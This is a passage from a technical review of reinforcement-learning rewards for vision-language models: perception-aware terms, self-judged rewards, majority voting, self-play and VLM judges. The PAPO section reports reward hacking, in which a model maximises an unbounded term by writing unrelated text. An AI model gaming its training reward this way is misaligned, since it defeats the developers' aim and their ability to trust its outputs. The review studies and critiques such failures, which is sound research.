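| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

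PRCO leads DAPO by 1.3 to 2.2 points, much less than its gain over the untrained models, and it generates more text. *Seeing with You* reports that PRCO with four answers per caption beats DAPO with twelve answers per question, but PRCO also writes four captions per question, so it generates sixteen answers plus the captions. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with eight captions per question than with four.

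PRCO needs no outside reader, but its reward, like MoCA's, can miss false statements. After training, PRCO writes a caption in a separate pass before each answer, while MoCA's policy answers in a single response and no longer needs the reader.

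## Rewards read from the model's own probabilities

MoCA and PRCO score a description by whether a reader can answer the question from it. Other methods use the probabilities that the VLM assigns to the tokens it writes, so they need neither a reader nor a separate description. A program can recompute these probabilities with the image hidden. If "10" in "GE = 10" becomes much less likely, the model relied on the figure to write it. If the probability hardly changes, the model was probably following the text.

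PAPO trains the model to make this difference larger. PRPO uses the difference to choose which tokens the outcome reward affects most. PDCR uses it to separate perception steps from reasoning steps, and rewards each step for making the known answer more likely. All three rewards are self-judged, although the methods also use known answers. CSR used the model's probabilities too, but it rewarded sentences just for being likely.

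### PAPO: comparing the image with a masked copy

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and examined 200 of its wrong answers by hand. They traced 67% of these to perception errors, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure.

Their method, PAPO, blackens a random 60% of the image's patches and computes how likely the same response o to question q would have been with the masked image:

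$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})},\qquad \text{KL}_{\text{prcp}}=r-\log r-1$$

PAPO adds γ·KL<sub>prcp</sub> to the GRPO objective, so training increases the KL term. If the token "10" has a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one, the ratio r is 4 and the KL term is 4 − 1.39 − 1 = 1.61. For a word like "the", with a probability of 0.9 either way, r is 1 and the KL term is 0.

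The formula has no upper limit. If the probability with the masked image fell to 0.008, the term would rise to about 94. The term also grows when r falls below 1, which happens when hiding the image makes a token more likely; for example, an r of 0.25 gives 0.64. The term therefore favours any effect of the image on the response, and it applies equally to responses with right and wrong answers.

Masking at random worked better than masking the most salient regions. Blackening the whole image gave a smaller gain, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning to attend to the image regardless of its content.

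### What PAPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained on about 39,000 questions and tested on eight benchmarks. The averages below treat the vision-centric part of MathVerse as a ninth benchmark.

| Model and algorithm | Without PAPO's term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
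| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, is misleading because the DAPO run without the term collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues gave DAPO an ordinary entropy penalty, which discourages scattered predictions, it scored 62.3, reducing PAPO's gain to 0.9 points. At 7 billion parameters, PAPO's gain over GRPO also shrinks to 0.2 points when both are trained without the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Dropping that penalty raised GRPO's average to 61.3, compared with 61.5 for PAPO. The gain was clearer at 3 billion parameters, where PAPO scored 53.2 and GRPO 50.2 in the same comparison.

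About 60% of the 7B model's gain over GRPO came from one test, counting objects in synthetic scenes, where the score rose from 73.9 to 89.8.

Wang and colleagues also repeated their error count and found 30.5% fewer perception errors. They then checked how PAPO handled 60 questions whose images the GRPO model had misread. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, still misread the image in 24%, and made another kind of error on 25%. This sample overstates the improvement because it includes only GRPO's failures. GRPO would probably have got some of them right on a second attempt, and the sample excludes images that only PAPO misread.

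The extra pass with the masked image lengthened each training step from 259 to 367 seconds for the 7B model, or 42%.

### When the term takes over

Since the term has no upper limit, a model can keep raising it long after its answers have stopped improving. With γ = 0.02, the 3B model gained 2 points over GRPO. With γ = 0.04, its average fell from 47.9 to 34.4. The 7B model was more sensitive and collapsed at 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues added a safeguard. A fully black comparison image also made the collapse happen sooner.

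The collapsed 7B model began its solutions sensibly but then filled them with unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated the collapsed model's responses about 18% less relevant to the question than the GRPO model's. The term also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which suggests that the collapsed model had learned to write unpredictable text whose probabilities changed a lot with the image. This kind of reward hacking can happen without a judge making a mistake.

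Two warning signs appeared during training. More tokens moved past GRPO's clipping limit, and the model's predictions became more scattered with both the original and the masked image. The remedy, which Wang and colleagues call Double Entropy Loss, penalises scattered predictions in both cases. They compared it with three alternatives on the 7B model:

| Safeguard | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|
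| Stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model | No collapse | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty with the original image | No collapse | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Collapse delayed | – |
| Entropy penalty with both | No collapse | 61.7 |

Training with γ = 0.04 still failed with the remedy, and at γ = 0.02 the remedy did not prevent the collapse when its coefficient was 0.01 instead of 0.05.

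### PRPO: a different weight for each token

PAPO applies its term to every token, but Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, found that masking the image has a small effect on most tokens and a large effect on a few, mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Their method, VPPO, updates only the 40% of tokens in each response that depend most on the image. It also gives somewhat larger updates to responses whose tokens depend more on the image on average.

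Li, Li and colleagues (2026) refined this approach in *PRPO*. They first sorted the failures of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse and found that most came from perception, such as looking at the wrong region or extracting the wrong number. Some of these mistakes stayed within one step and others carried over into later ones. Failures of reasoning alone were relatively rare. This agrees with the 67% that Wang and colleagues found, but both counts come mainly from mathematics with diagrams. Li and colleagues, like *Seeing with You*, also count a chain of mistakes as perceptual if it began with a misreading.

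PRPO makes two measurements for each token. S<sub>t</sub> is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original image and with a heavily masked one. S′<sub>t</sub> is the same quantity for a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. A large S′<sub>t</sub> means that the prediction is unstable. The two combine into a score:

$$\text{RVD}_t=S_t\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{S'_t}{S_t+\eta}\right)$$

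Here η is a small constant. If S<sub>t</sub> is 0.8 and S′<sub>t</sub> is 0.1, the score is about 0.7. If S′<sub>t</sub> is 0.7, the score drops to 0.1. An S-shaped curve then converts the score into a multiplier for the token's advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\hat A\cdot\left(0.1+\frac{3.9}{1+e^{-2(\text{RVD}_t-\mu)}}\right)$$

Unless the code rescales the scores, PRPO favours visual tokens only moderately. The curve runs from 0.1 to 4, and Li and colleagues set its midpoint μ at the 25th percentile of the scores. Most scores are below 0.1, so μ is close to 0. A token that ignores the image then gets a multiplier of about 2, and one with a score of 0.7 gets about 3.2. These printed values don't support the paper's description of the curve as suppressing tokens with low scores.

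| Training | 3B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| PAPO, built on DAPO | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| VPPO | 52.1 | 60.8 |
| PRPO | 54.0 | 62.5 |

PRPO beat VPPO by 1.9 and 1.7 points. Without the noise test, the 7B model averaged 61.2, so the test accounts for 1.3 points. Li and colleagues also report a lead of more than 11 points over DAPO after equal training time. However, their DAPO scores match those of the run that collapsed in the PAPO experiments, and more training was very unlikely to help that model.

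### PDCR: rewarding growing confidence in the known answer

PAPO and PRPO measure only whether the image affects the response. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, also measure whether each step brings the model closer to the right answer. They adapted the idea from PACR, an earlier method for text-only reasoning. PDCR works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and a program splits them into steps at line breaks or the ends of sentences.
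2. After each step k, the program computes the model's confidence in the known answer Y, given the image, the question and the steps H<sub>≤k</sub> written so far. The gain is the change in confidence that the step produces:

$$c_k=\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid I,q,H_{\le k}),\qquad g_k=c_k-c_{k-1}$$

3. Each step's return G<sub>k</sub> is its own gain plus the gains of later steps, which count for less the further away they are.
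4. A visual dependence score compares the probability of the step h<sub>k</sub> with the real image and with a blank white one:

$$V_k=\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I,q,H_{<k})-\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I_{\text{white}},q,H_{<k})$$

5. The program sorts steps with high scores into a perception group and the rest into a reasoning group. It finds the cut-off with Otsu's method, which minimises the variation within the two groups. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.4, for example, would split between 0.3 and 2.0.
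6. Within each group, the program rescales the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
7. The final advantage of a step is 0.7 times the usual outcome advantage plus 0.3 times the rescaled return.

If a step raises the probability of the known answer from 0.1 to 0.4, its gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Steps differ in their returns, so they can receive a signal even when all eight answers are right or all are wrong.

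### Why the groups need separate scales

PACR rescales all steps together. Yoon and colleagues found that only 31.4% of steps were perception and 68.6% were reasoning, so reasoning steps mostly determine the scale. If their returns vary widely, the differences between perception steps almost disappear. Suppose these six steps come from several attempts at the chord problem:

| Step | Group | Return | Rescaled together | Rescaled by group |
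|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GE is 10" | Perception | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1 |
| "DF is a chord" | Perception | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| "RG is a radius" | Perception | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| "DE = √(26² − 10²)" | Reasoning | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "DGE is a right triangle, so Pythagoras applies" | Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "DE = 26 − 10" | Reasoning | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single scale, which runs from −2.0 to 3.0, the best and worst perception steps differ by only 0.08. The weight of 0.3 reduces this to a difference of 0.024 in their advantages, which is negligible compared with the outcome reward. With separate scales, the weighted difference is 0.3.

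Separate scales can also amplify noise. For example, perception returns of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would become 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the steps were almost equally useful.

### How well PDCR works and how well it sorts

Yoon and colleagues trained on the 47,000 examples of Vision-SR1 and tested on the same seven benchmarks. *PDCR*'s supplement adds the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
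|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| GRPO, replacing groups that give no signal | 44.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Confidence growth on a single scale (PACR) | 44.4 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| PDCR with random groups | 44.1 | 52.3 | – |
| PDCR | 45.2 | 52.9 | 59.1 |

Confidence growth on a single scale added at most 0.3 points to the stronger version of GRPO. Sorting the steps by visual dependence instead of at random added 1.1 points for the 3B model and 0.6 for the 7B model. The 7B model's total gain over GRPO was 1.4 points, about the same as Vision-SR1's 1.5-point gain over its own outcome-only baseline. PACR took about 50% longer to train than GRPO, and PDCR took slightly longer still, but both produced shorter responses.

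To check the sorting, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps of 10,000 responses as perception or reasoning. Two people independently labelled 100 steps and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. GPT-5's agreement with their consensus was 0.79. PDCR's sorting matched GPT-5's labels for 76.2% of steps, compared with 67.5% for the best rule that always put a fixed share of steps in the perception group.

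The accuracy of 76.2% is only 7.6 points higher than labeling every step as reasoning would achieve, since 68.6% of the steps were reasoning. Replacing the white image with a blurred or noisy one barely changed the accuracy, but using a rotated copy lowered it to 65.9%, probably because the model could still read the rotated image.

Otsu's method also always produces two groups, even if no step uses the image. The main paper applies it to the steps of all eight responses together, while the pseudocode in the supplement applies it to each response separately. In the pseudocode's version, a response that never uses the image would still have some steps labeled "perception".

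### Dependence on the image is not correctness

None of these measurements compares a statement with the image. In the earlier bar-chart example, a model misread "April 30, May 50" as "April 40, May 60". Hiding the chart makes the false numbers much less likely, just as it would the correct ones. PAPO's term and PRPO's multiplier can therefore be as large for the misreading as for a correct reading. PRPO's noise test removes unstable readings, but a consistent misreading can pass it.

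PDCR does no better if the question asks how much sales rose. The false numbers also give the known answer, 20, so they can raise the model's confidence in it as much as the true ones. If the question asks for May's sales, the known answer is 50, and the misreading lowers both the confidence and the outcome reward, but this protection comes from the known answer rather than the measure of visual dependence.

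Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, tested the link between dependence and correctness in supervised fine-tuning. They gave more weight either to tokens that the image makes more likely or to tokens that it makes less likely. Each cell shows CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, the percentage of captions with an invented object, followed by recall:

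| Model and training data | Standard training | More weight on tokens the image makes likelier | More weight on tokens it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.2 / 78.3 | 56.8 / 78.6 | 51.2 / 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 150,000 instructions | 57.0 / 78.7 | 52.2 / 79.3 | 48.8 / 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.6 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 77.8 | 51.0 / 76.6 |
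| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 descriptions | 51.0 / 76.3 | 52.8 / 79.1 | 47.8 / 74.4 |
| Bunny 8B, 71,000 descriptions | 44.4 / 74.4 | 44.0 / 75.9 | 40.4 / 73.5 |

Emphasising image-dependent tokens raised recall every time, so the models reported more of what was in the image. But hallucination rose in two cases and fell in three, which only partly supports Shen and colleagues' conclusion that it increases. The opposite emphasis reduced hallucination in all five cases, usually with some loss of recall. Dependence on the image seems to be a better indicator of how much a model reports than of how accurate its reports are, at least without an outcome reward.

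A second experiment tested whether a model's dependence on the image shows that it has enough evidence to answer. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, hid the object that a question was about and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The average fall was 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they hid a random area of the same size, so the model did use the object. But the size of the fall did not distinguish 1,000 answerable questions from 1,000 unanswerable ones. It scored 0.5004, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other signal they tried exceeded 0.55, so the problem may be partly the model, InstructBLIP, which is old, and newer models may do better.

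In trained models, more dependence on the image helped with counting but hardly at all with hallucination. *Evidence-RL* (2026) found that PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CountBench, a counting test, from 81.8 to 90.9, while VPPO raised it to 85.9. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination and visual illusions, the model scored 68.6 before this training, 69.5 with PAPO and 68.2 with VPPO.

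*Evidence-RL* proposes a narrower test. It erases the features of the object that probably contains the evidence and checks whether this lowers the response's probability more than erasing other regions of the same size. A correct answer that depends on the object gets a higher reward than one that does not. The model trained this way averaged 67.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for PAPO, though differences in training data may explain part of the lead. The test can detect when a response relies on the wrong part of an image, but not when the model misreads the right part, such as the relevant bar in a chart.

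### Which methods still need a known answer

| Method | What the model's probabilities determine | What the known answer determines |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | An extra term that favours dependence on the image | The outcome reward; it does not affect the extra term |
| VPPO and PRPO | How strongly each token learns | Whether a response becomes more or less likely |
| PDCR | Which steps count as perception, and how much each raises confidence | The outcome reward, and the answer in which confidence should grow |
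| *Evidence-RL* | Whether the response relies on the chosen region | Most of the reward, since a wrong answer earns little |

All of these methods need a known answer for every training question. PAPO's term could work without one, but training would then lack the outcome reward to counteract the kind of collapse that Wang and colleagues saw.

In *ThinkWise*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a related signal, the share of the model's attention that goes to image tokens. They give the perception bonus only for right answers, and they caution that the signal is not "an absolute measure of perceptual correctness".

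*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward that doesn't require known answers. It measures how much the whole response, rather than a few tokens, depends on the image and on the question. Low model confidence can reduce the reward, but high confidence cannot raise it. A confident misreading can still score well if it depends on both the image and the question, and unlike a majority vote, the reward does not depend on whether the model's other attempts agree.

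## Self-set tasks and majority votes without outside labels

A reward that needs no known answers would let a model train on any image. A program can compute exact answers to puzzles such as those in *SSL4RL*, but other methods have the model supply the answer. In ViPER, the model writes critiques and editing instructions and then learns to reproduce them. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. Both methods have raised benchmark scores, but voting rewards any mistake the model makes consistently.

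### ViPER: critiques and edits as answers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ViPER*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on two tasks, moving from the whole image to small details. The first, caption self-refining, has 7,000 examples and works as follows:

1. The model describes an image.
2. Qwen-Image, an image generator, draws a new picture from the description alone.
3. The model compares the two pictures and lists the errors and omissions in its description that explain the differences.
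4. During training, the model sees only the original image and the description, and has to produce the same list.

In one example, the model described a cake with flower decorations and a plaque reading "Muletokyo". In its list, the model corrected the plaque's text to "Myuke Tokyo" and the flowers to the calyx of a fruit.

The second task, visual-operation prediction, has 3,000 examples. The model picks something in the image that is hard to recognise and writes an instruction for a small edit, such as scattering chopped scallions over some pastries. OmniGen2, another image generator, makes the edit. During training, the model sees both images and has to work out the instruction.

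For both tasks, a text-similarity model called BGE-M3 compares each sentence of the response with the stored list or instruction. A sentence matches if its similarity to any stored item is at least 0.85. The reward is

$$R=0.05\,R_{\text{format}}+0.95\cdot\frac{\text{matching sentences}}{\text{all sentences}}\cdot\frac{\text{characters in matching sentences}}{\text{all characters}}$$

If three of four equally long sentences match, the product of the two fractions is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The formula does not penalise a response for leaving out stored items. If the list contains five errors, a response that names only one of them earns full marks, so the reward favours saying little.

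### How much of ViPER is the model's own

To compute the reward, BGE-M3 compares the response with text that a Qwen model wrote. Two generators make the images, and CLIP and a language model filter out failed edits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the critiques and instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model apparently trained on the same dataset and so learned from a larger model's answers.

The redrawn picture gives the model information that it lacks during training, so its stored critique can be better than one written from the original image alone. But the critique can also be wrong if Qwen-Image draws an accurate description badly and the model attributes the mismatch to the description. The editing instructions are more reliable because a successful edit makes the instruction an accurate description of the change, much as the error in *ViCrit* is known because the method planted it.

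ViPER raised the 7B model's average over seven benchmarks from 64.4 to 66.0 and the 3B model's from 58.7 to 60.4. The largest gain was in MMStar's fine-grained perception category, where the 7B model improved from 55.6% to 61.6%, or 15 more correct answers out of 250. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model with GRPO on about 39,000 questions with known answers, mostly about mathematics and diagrams, and its average hardly changed, at 64.3. The choice of task can therefore matter more than having known answers.

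Zhang and colleagues call ViPER a closed loop, in which the improving model generates new training data, but they report no scores by round. They found only that training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone, and that training on them in order worked better than mixing them.

### Majority voting as a reward

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, introduced a simpler method called MM-UPT. The model writes G responses to a question about an image, and a program extracts the answers ŷ<sub>i</sub>. The most common answer y* takes the place of the known answer:

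$$y^*=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y],\qquad r_i=\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y^*]$$

The rest is ordinary GRPO. Suppose a photo shows seven birds, one of them partly behind another, and the question asks how many there are. Of eight responses, five answer 6, two answer 7 and one answers 8:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
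| 6 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 7 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 8 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote makes the wrong count more likely and the right one less likely. The next time the model sees the photo, perhaps seven of eight responses will answer 6. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Once all eight responses agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward for that question can't correct the mistake.

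### When agreement tracks the truth

Wei and colleagues explain why voting can work with a simple case. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each response is independently right with probability p. The chance that the majority of n responses is right is

$$P=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With nine responses, the probability that the majority is correct is 0.90 when p is 0.7, but only 0.27 when p is 0.4. If there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, so it can still win the vote when the model is right 40% of the time, if the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

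This condition has to hold for each question, and average accuracy doesn't guarantee it. A model with 70% accuracy might answer 70% of the questions correctly every time and the other 30% wrongly every time. The majority vote would then be wrong on 30% of the questions, just as a single response would be.

Perception errors are especially likely to repeat in this way. An arithmetic slip may occur in one response and not in the next, because the model samples its words at random. But the image encoder normally turns the same image into the same vectors every time. If it merges the two overlapping birds into one, all eight responses start from the same faulty information. They then agree because of that shared error, and sampling more responses makes the wrong majority more certain.

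*Timbre* (2026) also warns that systematic perception errors can produce a consistent but wrong consensus. It combines answers from four views of each problem, using altered images and reworded questions. The kind of change that seems more reliable gets more weight. This can expose an answer that depends on how the image happens to look, but every view still passes through the same encoder, and altering the image may hide the relevant detail.

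Wrong votes do not always ruin training, because each update combines many questions. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the effect depends on whether the reward errors share a component across the batch. Unrelated errors can largely cancel out. But an encoder that regularly merges overlapping objects would cause undercounts across many images, and these errors would all push the model in the same direction.

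### Results of majority voting

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on existing datasets with the answers hidden. Before training, it averaged 49.5 on four benchmarks of visual mathematics.

| Training questions | GRPO with known answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| GeoQA | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| MMR1 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| ThinkLite-11K | – | 44.1 |

On the first three datasets, training with majority votes worked nearly as well as training with known answers. On ThinkLite-11K, which contains questions the model rarely answers correctly, training with majority votes lowered its performance on all four benchmarks. Agreement among responses rose steadily during training on MMR1, but it would also rise if a model were settling on wrong answers, so it can't be used to detect that problem.

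Voting did worse on tests closer to perception. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on Geometry3K, GeoQA and MMR1 in *When Models Judge Themselves*. The model's score on ChartQA fell from 85.7 to between 82.6 and 85.4. On MMVP, which asks about visual details that image encoders tend to confuse, the score changed from 77.2 to 76.4, 77.4 and 74.6. Voting also lowered the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MathVision from 53.0 to 51.7.

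On two mathematics benchmarks, training with majority votes also reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, from 57% to 48%. Training with known answers reduced it to 53%. Voting made the model more consistent partly by suppressing correct alternative answers.

Wu and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the share of responses that give the same answer, multiplied by a factor based on a judge's score. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. With the paper's printed settings, the factor ranges only from about 0.94 to 1.03. In the bird example, the wrong answer would earn at least 0.58 and the right one at most 0.26, so the judge's score cannot overturn a clear majority. The method nevertheless raised the average on MathVision and DynaMath from 22.7 to 27.6, compared with 24.5 for majority voting, and it raised MMVP to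 between 77.6 and 79.8. The judge may help mainly by distinguishing better from worse reasoning among responses with the same answer.

### Models that write their own questions

Majority voting still needs questions, but a model can write those too. In *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a VLM, the questioner, writes questions about unlabelled images, and another, the reasoner, answers them. The two take turns training. If c is the share of the reasoner's responses that give the most common answer, the questioner earns

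$$r=1-|2c-1|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when c is 0.5, which encourages questions that the reasoner finds difficult but not hopeless. The reasoner then trains by majority vote on questions where c is between 0.25 and 0.75.

In the bird example, c is 5/8, so the question scores 0.75 before any penalty and enters the training set with the wrong answer. The filter keeps questions on which the model's responses differ enough to give GRPO a signal, but it also discards those with the most decisive votes.

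Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, also train a question writer and an answerer from one model, using about 6,000 images. The answerer gives five responses to each question, and an answer that appears k times earns a reward of (k/5)<sup>0.7</sup>, before a penalty for length. Three matching answers therefore earn 0.70 each and a lone answer earns 0.32, whether or not they are right.

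This graded reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on ChartQA from 84.0 to 86.7, and its average over eight benchmarks by 1.3 points. A plain majority-vote reward lowered the average by 0.4 points. Thawakar and colleagues got their gains by training only small added sets of parameters. The gain disappeared when they updated the whole model, and they attribute this to overfitting to early biases.

### Gains and declines over successive rounds

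*EvoLMM* trains in one continuous run, while *VisPlay* trains in separate rounds. Some of *VisPlay*'s published averages do not match its scores on the seven individual benchmarks, so the averages below are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
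| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

The 7B Qwen model lost most of its round 1 gain in round 2, and MiMo finished below its starting point, although He and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. More than half of the 3B model's gain in round 1 came from HallusionBench, where its score rose from 32.8 to 91.8. HallusionBench uses yes/no questions, so 32.8 is worse than guessing, probably because the untrained model failed to give many of its answers in a usable form.

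*VisPlay* also compares its method with GRPO training of the same Qwen models on the dataset's own questions and answers. The overall averages were similar, but without HallusionBench, *VisPlay* averaged 41.9 at 3 billion parameters and 42.9 at 7 billion, compared with 43.7 and 48.0 for training with known answers.

The majority answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. By another model's estimate, 72% of the majority answers to questions about 200 images were right in round 1, 65% in round 2 and 61% in round 3. The reasoner still improved on all three sets of questions, so the falling share of correct labels did not immediately lead to worse performance.

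Papers disagree on whether models keep improving with longer training. *EVE* (2026) reports that *VisPlay*, *EvoLMM* and *MM-Zero* get worse over successive iterations, and attributes this to inaccurate labels. But *MM-Zero* (2026), in which the model trains on images it generates itself, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's average was still rising in round 5, when it reached 56.6%. In *RISE* (2026), performance kept improving but the gains shrank, possibly because the model learns less from majority votes as it gets stronger. *Vision-Zero* (Wang et al., 2026) alternates between a self-play game and training with verifiable rewards, because self-play alone often reaches a plateau.

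More accurate labels may postpone such a plateau. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check labels from this kind of training. They found that 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of labels from a model judge. In their method, a program works out the answer from individual facts about the image, and the VLM only confirms those facts one at a time. People judged 94% of the resulting answers correct. The gains were still growing after three rounds, when they reached 3.84 points for a 2-billion-parameter model. But the VLM checks the facts with its own encoder, so a detail that the encoder always misreads could still produce a wrong label.

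## Vision-language models tested as judges

Majority voting treats a model's agreement with itself as a sign that it is right. RLAIF-V and several later methods more directly ask a VLM whether a response is correct. Researchers have tested such verdicts, without training a policy on them, by comparing them with human preferences or by giving the judge responses with known errors. MoCA's reader was also compared with human judgments, but only on whether descriptions were sufficient.

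### The case for and against self-judgement

The main argument for self-judgement is that checking one claim, such as "the fence is red", is a narrower task than getting every detail right in a long description. In RLAIF-V, open models agreed with people much more often when they checked claims one by one than when they scored whole responses. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, give a possible reason based on earlier studies, which found that VLMs attend less to the image as they write more text. A model may therefore get a detail wrong late in a long caption but still answer a short question about it correctly.

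The main argument against using a vision-language model to judge its own output is that the same image encoder is used for writing and judging, so asking a second question can't recover a detail that the encoder lost. The model also has the same biases about what scenes usually contain, so it may confirm an object that isn't in the image for the same reason it mentioned the object in the first place.

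A judge can fail because it can't perceive a fact in an image, or because it perceives the fact but doesn't use it. Suppose a photo shows a red fence, and a response calls the fence blue. One judge approves the response because it also perceives the fence as blue. Another answers "red" when asked about the colour but approves the response anyway. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the misperception "insufficient perceptual capability" and the failure to use a correct perception "response anchoring".

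### Self-judgement with and without the image

In *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, then showed it each image and description and asked, "Is the description accurate?" The self-judgement score is the logit of the answer "Yes". They compared this score with FaithScore, an automatic measure of the share of a description's facts that are correct. They also removed the image and asked again. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two scores put the descriptions in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

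| Model | Self-judgement and FaithScore | Self-judgement with and without the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The self-judgements are informative, and they depend more on the image than on the text alone. Yang and colleagues treat the correlation with the image-free score as bias. Some of that correlation may be harmless, because implausible statements are more often false, so even a perfect judge would tend to rate them lower.

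Each image had only one description, so these correlations may partly reflect that some images are easier to describe than others. DPO and GRPO need a judge that can rank several responses to the same image. A second experiment is closer to this. LLaVA wrote a caption one sentence at a time and chose each sentence from several candidates by its own score. To remove the influence of the text, Yang and colleagues subtracted the image-free score:

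$$S=(1+\alpha)\,S_{\text{image}}-\alpha\,S_{\text{no image}},\qquad \alpha=1$$

Suppose "the horses stand on grass" and "the fence is red" both score 12 with the image, but 11 and 7 without it. Their final scores are 2 × 12 − 11 = 13 and 2 × 12 − 7 = 17, so the model keeps the sentence about the fence, whose score depends more on the image.

| How the model chose each sentence | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) | Invented share of object mentions (CHAIR<sub>i</sub>) |
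|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.4% | 8.0% |
| By self-judgement | 19.0% | 6.2% |
| By self-judgement minus the image-free score | 15.2% | 5.0% |

Both steps helped, although the results don't include recall, so the model may have favoured sentences that name fewer objects. The subtraction also can't correct a misperception. If the model wrongly sees the fence as blue, "the fence is blue" scores high with the image and lower without it, just as a true sentence would.

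Yang and colleagues then used the score to choose pairs for DPO, which lowered LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 48.8% to 27.1%. RLAIF-V, which used a stronger model as the labeller, reached 21.2%. The two methods also used different amounts of data, so the gap can't be attributed to the judges alone.

### Judges that accept a response's account of the image

Park and colleagues measured how often each of the two failures occurs. They took correct responses and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They counted an error when a judge rated the altered response at least as highly as the correct one. They then asked the judge the visual question directly, and attributed the error to poor perception if it answered wrongly and to anchoring if it answered correctly.

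| Judge | Correct judgements | Errors from poor perception | Errors from anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a VLM trained to judge | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Anchoring accounts for 54% of Qwen's errors and 60% of Flex-Judge's. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because a judge that guesses the answer to the direct question counts as having seen the detail.

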